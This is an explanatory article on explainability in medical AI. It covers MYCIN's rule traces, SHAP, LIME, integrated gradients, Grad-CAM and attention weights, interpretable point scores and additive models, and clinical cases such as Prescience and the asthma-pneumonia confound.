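# Explainability of medical AI: explanation methods and what clinicians, regulators and patients need from them

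## What counts as an explanation of a clinical prediction

Medical AI systems use patient data to estimate whether a disease is present, how likely a future event is, or how well a treatment will work. Explainability is the degree to which such a system can show which inputs or internal parts led to its output. Medical programs of the 1970s could print the reasoning behind their advice, but the neural networks now on the market for reading medical images cannot, so researchers have developed many methods for explaining their outputs. These methods produce different kinds of explanation, from a score for each laboratory value to a coloured map over an X-ray, and people want explanations for different reasons.

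### How a clinical prediction model works

A clinical prediction model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers collect the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. A clinician can then enter a new patient's data and get a probability or a category. Before anyone relies on that output, the model needs to be validated, which means measuring its accuracy on patients who were not in the training data. External validation uses patients from other institutions.

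Heart disease gives a simple example of a risk score. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, work with a public dataset of 1,189 records from five hospital systems. It has 11 features, among them age, sex, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and an outcome: coronary artery disease or none. One of the models they fit is a logistic regression, which has the form

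log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of disease, the x's are the patient's values and the b's are the parameters. Each parameter can be interpreted on its own, because raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds of disease by e to the power b₁, whatever the other values are. A reader could redo the whole prediction with a pocket calculator. Their other model, a random forest, averages the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits. A person can follow one small tree but can hardly follow all the trees in a forest.

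(Strictly, this score detects disease that is already there. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, keep "risk prediction" for events still to come and call the detection of existing disease diagnosis, though they concede that the boundary blurs for images.)

An image classifier can grade prostate cancer from a tissue slide. A scanner turns the slide into an image of a billion pixels or more, which software usually cuts into small tiles. The network's inputs are the colour values of the pixels. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The last layer gives a probability for each grade. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares these probabilities with the grades that pathologists assigned and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

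The developer can print every one of those weights, of which there may be millions, but none of them translates into a statement like "one more unit of this multiplies the odds by that", which is what made the regression readable. A single pixel has no medical meaning, and a weight in a middle layer multiplies a quantity that nobody has named. The weight's effect on the output also depends on the other weights and on the image, because the functions between the layers are non-linear.

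### MYCIN and the printed rule

MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules that came from medical experts rather than being learned from patient records. One rule identifies an organism as *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8, if it is gram-negative (a staining result) and spherical.

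*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. During a consultation, the program kept a "history tree", a record of each goal it pursued, the rules it tried for that goal and whether each rule succeeded. If MYCIN asked whether an infection was acquired in hospital, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was applying: the organism was already known to be a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, so if the infection was not acquired in hospital, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moved one goal up the tree, to the identity of the organism. Typing HOW moved down the tree to the evidence for an earlier step. For the gram stain, MYCIN replied that the physician had supplied it in question 11.

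All this was possible because the experts had written the rules in the vocabulary of medicine. A translation routine turned the rules' code into English, so a printed rule could serve as the explanation. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN project, the team first added a command that displayed the current rule in program code as a debugging aid, and only later saw that an English version would help physicians. Almost ten years later, the group surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

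MYCIN's explanations were highly faithful, meaning that they matched what the system computed, but they sometimes left users dissatisfied. The rules lacked what the retrospective calls support knowledge, which is knowledge of the mechanism that makes a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. The gap affected students most because they did not already know the rules. Even a complete and accurate trace of a program's steps is therefore not a full medical justification.

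Learning from data removed the readable trace of how a system reached its prediction. A trained network also follows definite steps, but nobody wrote or named them. Developers can keep some readability by restricting the learned model to a short equation or a list of rules. Otherwise they have to reconstruct an explanation afterwards.

### Four ways of sorting the methods

The main division in the field is between interpretable models and post hoc explanations. A trained person can follow how an interpretable model gets from input to output. A post hoc explanation is produced after the prediction, by a separate procedure, for a model that nobody can read directly. Interpretability is a matter of degree. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) points out that a deep decision tree may be harder to interpret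 than a compact neural network, and that obscure input features make any model harder to interpret. An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot disagree. A post hoc explanation is an approximation, so it can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful to the model.

Methods also differ in scope. Some explain one prediction (local) and others the model as a whole (global). Padmanabhan and colleagues found that chest pain type and the slope of the ST segment, a feature of the electrocardiogram, ranked high across all patients in both of their heart-disease models. For one randomly chosen patient, they applied SHAP, which splits the gap between a patient's prediction and the average prediction into a share for each feature. Chest pain type lowered this patient's predicted risk by 15 percentage points, and ST slope raised it by 14. A doctor who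 had only the global ranking would know that both features mattered, but not whether each had raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk.

Model-specific methods work on only one type of model and require access to its internals, such as the gradients of a neural network (how fast the output changes as each internal value changes). Model-agnostic methods only require changing the inputs and observing the output, so a hospital could apply them to a vendor's closed product. They can be slow, because some run the model thousands of times for a single tissue slide.

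Finally, explanations differ in form. The user may receive feature scores, a heat map, a similar case, a clinical concept, a counterfactual or text. González-Alday, García-Cuesta and colleagues (2023) list all four distinctions in *A Scoping Review on the Progress, Applicability, and Future*.

| Method | Question | Readable or post hoc | Scope | Usable on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short regression, additive model, rule list, small tree | How does the model get from inputs to output? | Readable | Both | Itself | Coefficients, curves, rules |
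| Concept-bottleneck model | Which clinical findings led to the diagnosis? | Readable in its last step | Both | Itself | Concepts |
| Global surrogate | Which simple model reproduces most of the outputs? | Post hoc | Whole model | Any model | Rules or a tree |
| Permutation importance | Which inputs does the accuracy depend on? | Post hoc | Whole model | Any model | Feature scores |
| Partial dependence plot | How does predicted risk change, on average, with one input? | Post hoc | Whole model | Any model | Curve |
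| Individual conditional expectation plot | How would this patient's predicted risk change with one input? | Post hoc | One prediction | Any model | Curve |
| SHAP | How far did each input move this prediction from the average? | Post hoc | One prediction; summaries for the whole | Any model | Feature scores |
| LIME | Which inputs count in a simple model fitted around this patient? | Post hoc | One prediction | Any model | Feature scores |
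| Grad-CAM | Which image regions supported this class? | Post hoc | One prediction | Convolutional networks | Heat map |
| Occlusion | What happens to the output if a region is covered? | Post hoc | One prediction | Any image model | Heat map |
| TCAV | Is the output sensitive to a concept such as necrosis? | Post hoc | Whole model | Neural networks | Concept score |
| Prototypes | Which typical cases represent this group? | Either | Both | Depends on the method | Cases |
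| Influential instances | Which training patients affected the model or this output most? | Post hoc | Both | Depends on the method | Cases |
| Counterfactual explanation | What smallest change in the inputs would have changed the output? | Post hoc | One prediction | Any model | Altered values |
| Written rationale | What reasons accompany the answer? | Generated with or after the answer | One prediction | Models that produce language | Text |

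Research is unevenly spread across the categories in this table. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, surveyed more than 100 studies of tissue-slide analysis and found that most methods were post hoc, model-specific and local. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies that showed explanations to users. Of these, 51 used post hoc methods and 23 used explanations from the model itself, so most of the evidence on how people react to explanations concerns approximations of the model.

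Surveys classify some explanation methods differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues class attention weights, the numbers some networks use to weight parts of their input, as post hoc, while Innani and colleagues call them intrinsic because the network computes them while producing its output. Markus and colleagues treat LIME and a related technique, anchors (rules that keep a single prediction the same when other features change), as small substitute models. Other surveys group LIME with the feature scores, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classes anchors, counterfactuals and prototypes as example-based. These differences make counts of "post hoc" or "example-based" studies hard to compare between surveys.

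### Where the surveys disagree about words

The basic terms are less settled than the methods. Markus and colleagues call a system explainable if its model is interpretable by itself or comes with an interpretable and faithful explanation. An interpretable explanation is parsimonious and clear, meaning that it gives a single rationale and that similar patients get similar rationales. A faithful explanation is sound, meaning true to the model, and complete, meaning sufficient to compute the output from the input. Markus and colleagues conclude that feature scores, the most common kind of post hoc explanation, are not complete because they describe only part of the model.

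Padmanabhan and colleagues use "interpretability" for a model's overall behaviour and "explainability" for the rationale for an individual prediction. Mesinovic and colleagues treat explainability as the broadest term, which also covers bias, fairness and the user's experience of the system. Innani and colleagues accept a calibrated probability as explanatory evidence if it accompanies a cancer grade. This standard is generous, because a pathologist can learn from the probability how often predictions of this kind are right, but not which glands on the slide produced this one.

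The term "transparent" causes the most trouble in practice. Markus and colleagues call a model transparent if a person can interpret it directly. Innani and colleagues apply the word to the wider system and to what its makers disclose about it, as do Mesinovic and colleagues. A manufacturer could truthfully call a deep network transparent in this second sense even if no one can interpret the network directly.

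### Explaining a prediction and documenting a product

Documentation differs from explanation in the narrower sense, and many legal demands that mention transparency concern documentation. It covers the data behind the product, the tested accuracy, the results for subgroups of patients, the intended use and the known failures, and it is the same for every patient. An explanation in the narrower sense describes how the model arrives at its outputs, often for one patient at a time.

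The device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint principles on transparency in June 2024. The British edition, MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024), says they build on ten principles of good machine learning practice that the three agencies agreed in 2021. FDA's announcement, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes effective transparency as giving everyone who may deal with the device, including care providers, patients and payors, information that could affect risks and patient outcomes. A manufacturer can supply much of that information on a label or in a manual, without any method from the table above.

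A system can explain its predictions without any evidence that they are accurate. In the heart-disease example, Padmanabhan and colleagues provide rankings, curves and a breakdown for a single patient. Their subject was explanation, and they set no records aside for testing, so they did not measure accuracy on new patients. They warn that agreement between their two models about the important features is not evidence of predictive performance. A deep network can also have excellent external validation and a full account of its training data even though nobody can trace how it produces individual outputs.

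Documentation also meets some of the needs that lead people to seek explanations. Testing a model at another hospital is a more direct way to find out whether it will fail there than studying its feature scores. Markus and colleagues recommend external validation for this purpose, and they consider knowing how the data were collected at least as important as explainability.

### What people would use an explanation for

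ISO (2025), the international standards body, frames its technical specification on explainability around the objectives of different stakeholders. In medicine four groups matter most.

- A clinician would use an explanation to check whether the inputs behind a prediction make sense for this patient, and to justify the decision to colleagues.
- A regulator would use it to judge whether a product relies on clinically relevant evidence or on an accident of the data, such as the make of the scanner.
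- A patient would use it to understand a decision about their care and to question it if it seems wrong.
- A developer would use it to find and correct faults in the model.

The relative importance of faithfulness and ease of understanding depends on what the explanation is for. Markus and colleagues consider faithfulness more important for verifying a model or learning something new from it, purposes that fit developers and regulators. For communication between people, they prioritize ease of understanding, and they note that humans also adapt their explanations to the listener. Clinicians need explanations that are both faithful and easy to understand, often within a few minutes.

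An explanation can also serve different people's purposes. The MYCIN retrospective gives five reasons for wanting one: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two are goals of whoever wants the system used. Markus and colleagues point out that this can create a conflict, since a supplier who wants to build trust may gain by not disclosing the system's mistakes, while the user wants to know exactly where it goes wrong.

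## How feature-attribution methods work

Feature-attribution methods score how much each input contributed to one prediction. A heat map of these scores over an image is called a saliency map. Most of these methods change the input, or calculate how the output would respond to a change, and score each input by its effect on the output. Scores for the same patient and model can differ depending on which change the method uses.

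### Shapley values in a small example

A hypothetical model predicts the risk of death within 30 days from three findings: low oxygen (O), high blood lactate (L) and age over 75 (A).

| Findings present | None | O | L | A | OA | LA | OL | OLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 10% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 55% |

For a patient with all three findings, the model predicts 55%, which is 45 percentage points more than for a patient with none. A feature attribution has to divide those 45 points among the findings. If we add the findings one at a time and record each rise, the result depends on the order. Low oxygen adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 30 points if high lactate is already there (from 20% to 50%). The Shapley value of a finding is its average contribution over all possible orders, of which there are six for three findings.

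| Order | O adds | L adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| O, L, A | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| O, A, L | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| L, O, A | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| L, A, O | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| A, O, L | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| A, L, O | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 5 |

The Shapley values are therefore 20, 20 and 5 points, and they sum to 45. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and S ∪ {i} means S with i added, so the second bracket is the rise that i brings when S is already there. An exclamation mark stands for a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which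 exactly the features in S come before i. For low oxygen, the sets are none, L, A, and L with A, which gives

(1/3 × 10) + (1/6 × 30) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/3 × 30) = 20

### What the split hides

Low oxygen and high lactate each add 10 points alone but 40 points together. The Shapley calculation splits the extra 20 points equally between them, so a doctor who sees only the result (20, 20, 5) cannot tell that half of each 20 comes from the combination.

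A second invented model could add 20 percentage points for low oxygen, 20 for high lactate and 5 for age, whatever else the patient has. It would produce the same Shapley values for our patient as the first model. For a patient whose only risk factor is low oxygen, the first model predicts a 20% risk and the second 30%. A doctor who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which model was in use, or how far the predicted risk would fall if the oxygen were corrected.

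The split also depends on the baseline, the case that the method compares the patient with. Suppose a hospital uses the model only on a respiratory ward, and its baseline is a patient with low oxygen alone, for whom the model predicts 20%. Now there are 35 points to divide. High lactate gets 30, age gets 5, and low oxygen gets 0 because the patient and the baseline share it. If the baseline is instead an even mixture of patients with no findings and patients with low oxygen alone, the average prediction is 15%, and low oxygen gets 10, high lactate 25 and age 5. The patient and the model are the same in all three calculations, so a display of Shapley values needs to include the baseline.

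### From Shapley values to SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to predictions. They considered every explanation that adds one number per feature to a starting value. The interaction in the example disappears because this form has no term for a combination of features. They proved that, within this form, only the Shapley formula satisfies three conditions together.

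- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

The proof assumes a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. A finding such as high lactate can be absent, but a patient always has some blood pressure, and most models cannot run without a value for it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction over patients who share the patient's values for the features in S. When S is empty, this is the average prediction over all patients, which SHAP uses as its starting value.

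Averaging over patients who share several exact values is difficult because there may be few or none. Most versions of SHAP therefore assume that features are independent and fill in the remaining features with values from other patients' records. But clinical features are seldom independent. Combining a height from one record with a weight from another can create a patient unlike anyone in the training data, and the model's prediction for that patient is still included in the average.

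The number of feature sets is also a problem, because it grows from eight with three features to more than a billion with 30. One solution is to sample random orders of the features, add the patient's values in each order, record how much each value changes the output, and average each feature's changes over many orders. For a linear model with independent features, sampling is unnecessary because a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. The same holds for a logistic regression if the scores are in log odds.

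### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single prediction by fitting a small, readable model that imitates the original model on inputs close to that case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a patient whom a model has classified as having flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

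1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognize, each either present or absent. For a text the parts are words. For an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Perturb the case by switching off random selections of parts, for example by greying out patches. Repeat this many times; Ribeiro and colleagues give a running time for 5,000 samples.
3. Query the model on each altered case and record its output.
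4. Weight each altered case by its closeness to the original, so that a case with one part missing counts for more than a case with ten missing.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered case, π(z) is its closeness weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of parts in the explanation.

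The choice of closeness weight strongly affects the coefficients. In the three-finding example, all eight combinations can be queried. If the weight halves with each finding switched off, the fitted coefficients are about 23 points for low oxygen, 23 for high lactate and 5 for age. If the weight falls to a tenth each time, they are 28, 28 and 5, and the fitted formula gives a patient with no findings an impossible risk of about −7%. This doesn't matter for LIME's purpose, because the formula only has to be accurate near this patient, but the coefficients should not be applied to other patients. In Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for the weight, the user sets the width of the neighbourhood. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

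Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. The parts of the input chosen for the explanation may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, switching patches on and off will not reveal this. The model may also be so irregular near the case being explained that no simple formula fits, although LIME can measure and report how good the fit is.

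Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP are closely related. Their Kernel SHAP runs the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces LIME's closeness weight with one that follows from the three conditions above. This formula gives the most weight to sets with very few or nearly all features, and the regression has to match the starting value and the actual prediction exactly. For the invented example, Kernel SHAP returns 20, 20 and 5.

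### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Testing sets of pixels is slow. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, but an image network took about ten minutes per prediction. Methods for neural networks can use gradients instead, since one backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel.

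Gradient saliency uses this rate directly. Chaddad, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Explainable AI Techniques in Healthcare*, describe the version that squares it:

score of pixel i = ( ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ )²

where F(x) is the network's output for one class and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. A high score means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the output a lot, but because of the square the score does not show in which direction.

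The weakness of this method is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example in which the output rises in step with the input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a network already gives a tumour a probability close to 1, small changes to the pixels that led to that prediction may barely change the output.

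Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from a baseline image to the actual one:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here x is the actual image and x′ is the baseline, often a black image, which fades gradually into the actual image as α goes from 0 to 1. The integral averages the gradient for pixel i over all the images along this path, and the first factor multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes the result as the network's cumulative sensitivity to the feature between the two images. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the full difference in output.

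The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property similar to local accuracy in SHAP. Two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough for one image. The Shapley approach would need 10,000 runs of the network for a single ordering of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image.

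Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two measurements, which are 1 and 3 for this case and both 0 for the baseline. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first measurement, because it is the smaller one all along the straight path from the baseline to this case. The Shapley calculation gives each measurement half the credit, because raising only one of them from 0 leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

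With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for any pixel that is black in the actual image, so that pixel gets a score of zero however the network uses it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, because air looks dark on them and air in the wrong place can be a sign of disease.

Grad-CAM works with larger regions than single pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector in the last such layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that record how strongly the detector responded at each position. Grad-CAM calculates

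αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aᵏ )

In the first line, y is the network's score for one class before it is converted into a probability, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of grid positions. The weight αₖ is the average effect of feature map k on the class score. The second line computes the weighted sum of the feature maps, and ReLU replaces every negative total with zero. Software then enlarges the grid L to the size of the image and colours it in. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), needed a network with a particular final layer, and Grad-CAM removed that restriction. Of the 26 medical applications that Chaddad and colleagues tabulate, nine use Grad-CAM and five use CAM, mostly on lung images.

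### What a bright region means

A bright region in a Grad-CAM map means that the network strongly detected patterns there that raise the score for the class being explained. With integrated gradients, a high attribution means that the pixel accounts for part of the difference between the network's outputs for this image and a baseline image. Neither method identifies which property of the image affected the output. If the lower left lung is highlighted on an X-ray classified as pneumonia, the network may have responded to a white patch of infection, a drainage tube or the edge of the heart. The doctor has to work out which of these is plausible, and may settle on a medical reason that the network never used.

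The brightness of a Grad-CAM map does not show how confident the model is, because software commonly rescales each map to its own maximum. The strongest region looks equally bright whether the predicted probability is 51% or 99%. A dark region may have counted against the diagnosis, since ReLU discards negative totals. The map is also coarse. Many common networks reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the smooth edges in the final picture come from enlarging the grid.

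A map can highlight the wrong place even when the model is right. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method and found none, so they argued from axioms instead. Checking whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a hand-drawn box around the object does not settle the question either, because a network can legitimately use the surroundings. Researchers have since devised computer tests that catch some failures of the maps.

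### Attention weights

A pathology network with attention represents each tile of a slide as a list of numbers and gives the tile a weight between 0 and 1. The weights sum to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of the lists. Developers often display the weights as an explanation because the network already computes them.

A high attention weight means much of a tile's information passed to the next step. It does not show whether that information raised or lowered the predicted risk, and later layers may ignore it. In networks with several attention layers, the numbers for one tile may already contain information from other tiles, so the weight may not reflect what a person sees at that spot.

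### Low oxygen during surgery

Prescience, an early medical use of Shapley values, gave anesthesiologists a running estimate during surgery of the risk that a patient's blood oxygen saturation would drop to 92% or lower within five minutes. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained it on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals (*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, 2017; journal version 2018). The model combined 1,242 decision trees and used 3,905 features, including heart rate, drug doses, ventilator readings and words from clinical notes.

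To adapt the Shapley calculation, the team treated all the features from one monitor signal as a single group and filled in absent features from 20 representative cases. They also calculated the scores in log odds instead of probabilities, so a display could show each contribution as a multiplier of the odds. One patient's odds of low oxygen were 2.4 times the typical odds. A high body mass index multiplied them by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas in each breath) by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and all other factors by 1.2. On this scale, the three findings in the invented example would multiply the odds by about 2.8, 2.8 and 1.4. Producing an explanation took less than five seconds.

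In one recorded operation, the predicted risk rose suddenly, and the display attributed most of the rise to a drop in tidal volume. The patient's oxygen fell soon afterwards. The risk figure alone would not have drawn attention to the patient's breathing. To check whether the Shapley scores were faithful to the model, the team replaced one feature at a time with a typical value and compared the change in the output with that feature's score. The two agreed closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and inspired oxygen (0.81).

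Such a check describes the model's behavior rather than the patient's physiology. The model's predicted risk also rose at high levels of inspired oxygen, which Lundberg and colleagues suspect reflects the condition of the patients who receive it. They also warn that the model predicts what happens under usual care, so a patient who needs treatment may get a low predicted risk because anesthesiologists normally provide it.

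Five anesthesiologists tested Prescience on recorded cases. Forecasts were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that went on to low oxygen gets a higher risk estimate than one that did not (0.5 is guessing). For the five-minute forecast, the doctors scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with Prescience, while Prescience alone scored 0.81. When the doctors moved away from its estimate, they were wrong more often than right. The assisted doctors saw the risk figure and the explanation together, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation helped. The test also took place outside the operating room, and the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team planned to refine the system further before hospitals could deploy it.

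The scores also helped researchers decide what to study next. Current oxygen saturation ranked far above every other input, which led researchers to try to outperform anesthesiologists using that signal alone (*Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, 2017).

SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method in anesthesiology, although the prediction models are still rarely used at the bedside, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026). In a recent study on a subject close to that of Prescience, *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model on children's records from one South Korean hospital and tested them on 134 children from another. The models used one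 minute of monitor data to predict whether saturation would fall below 95% in the next minute. The model that performed best at the first hospital, which was tree-based like the one in Prescience, had an AUC of 0.86 there and 0.79 at the second. Every model had low precision, and the researchers expect a high rate of false alarms.

Baek and colleagues used SHAP to make plots covering all the patients, not to give explanations at the bedside. Oxygen saturation, inspired oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide had the largest scores, which the researchers describe as consistent with clinical intuition. They also retrained the models on oxygen saturation alone, and the AUC of the tree-based model fell from 0.86 to 0.77. This drop measures how much accuracy the other inputs add, which the SHAP plots do not show.

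The paper's account of its plots also shows how easily SHAP scores can be misread. Airway pressure, tidal volume and air volume per minute had mostly negative SHAP values, and the paper takes this to suggest that higher pressures and volumes may harm the patient. But if the plots explain the predicted risk of low oxygen, a negative score means that the input lowered that risk.

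## Models that can be read directly

The main types of interpretable model for patient records are point scores, rule lists and additive models. Images are harder to model this way, so researchers build networks with one readable step between the pixels and the diagnosis.

### Point scores and rule lists

With a point score, a clinician adds up a few whole numbers for findings such as age over 65 and looks up the total in a table of risks. Physicians have developed hundreds of these scores, mostly by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that learns the points from data. It looks for the set of points b that minimizes

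L(b) + λ × (number of points that are not zero)

L(b) is the error that ordinary logistic regression minimizes, and λ is the penalty for each item added to the score. Each point value must be a whole number from −10 to 10. Ten candidate items allow about 17 trillion combinations, so the algorithm needs mathematical shortcuts to avoid trying them all. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression is quicker, but Rudin reports that it tends to give inaccurate scores. One of her collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items by hand for a questionnaire on attention deficit disorder in adults before RiskSLIM helped him.

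A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits the case gives the prediction. MYCIN's rules came from experts, whereas the CORELS algorithm learns its rules from data. It minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

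### How to read an additive model

Point scores and rules have sharp cut-offs, so a patient's risk can jump on a birthday. A generalized additive model (GAM) can use a curve for each feature instead:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built their curves from many small decision trees. They then added terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for the pairs of features that explained most of the remaining error. A reader can view each pair as a heat map with one feature on each axis. In the earlier example of low oxygen and high lactate, the extra risk from having both would appear in its own map, whereas Shapley values divide it between the two findings.

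The height of a curve at the patient's value shows how much that feature adds to the log odds. In one model of death from pneumonia, the age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to +0.35 at 86. The baseline is −2.2, a risk of 10%. If every other term is zero, a 40-year-old has a risk of about 8% and an 86-year-old about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log odds, which raises these risks to at least about 19% and 30%. Because the same increase in log odds raises the two risks by different amounts, a doctor reading the curves also needs the conversion to probabilities.

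The software shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. Deleting a curve therefore does not bias the predictions up or down overall.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which learned if-then rules, was less accurate, but anyone could read its rules. One of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

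Pneumonia patients who also had asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, points out that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home, without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

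The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried that the networks contained other patterns of this kind that they could not identify. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team decided to use only readable models such as logistic regression, in which they could change the asthma coefficient by hand, and accepted the lower accuracy.

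Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. About 11% of these patients had died. In the model, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because patients with these conditions also received earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based method had never learned a rule about chest pain, so the original team had not known about that problem.

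Caruana and colleagues describe correcting the model by either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If the term is redrawn, an expert has to choose the size of the increase, because so few patients with asthma went without intensive care that it can hardly be estimated from the records.

A test on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error. Those patients received the same care, so a model that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma scores well on them. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under usual care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

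The repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. The asthma curve stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A curve that is wrong for the same reason but matches their expectations would go unnoticed.

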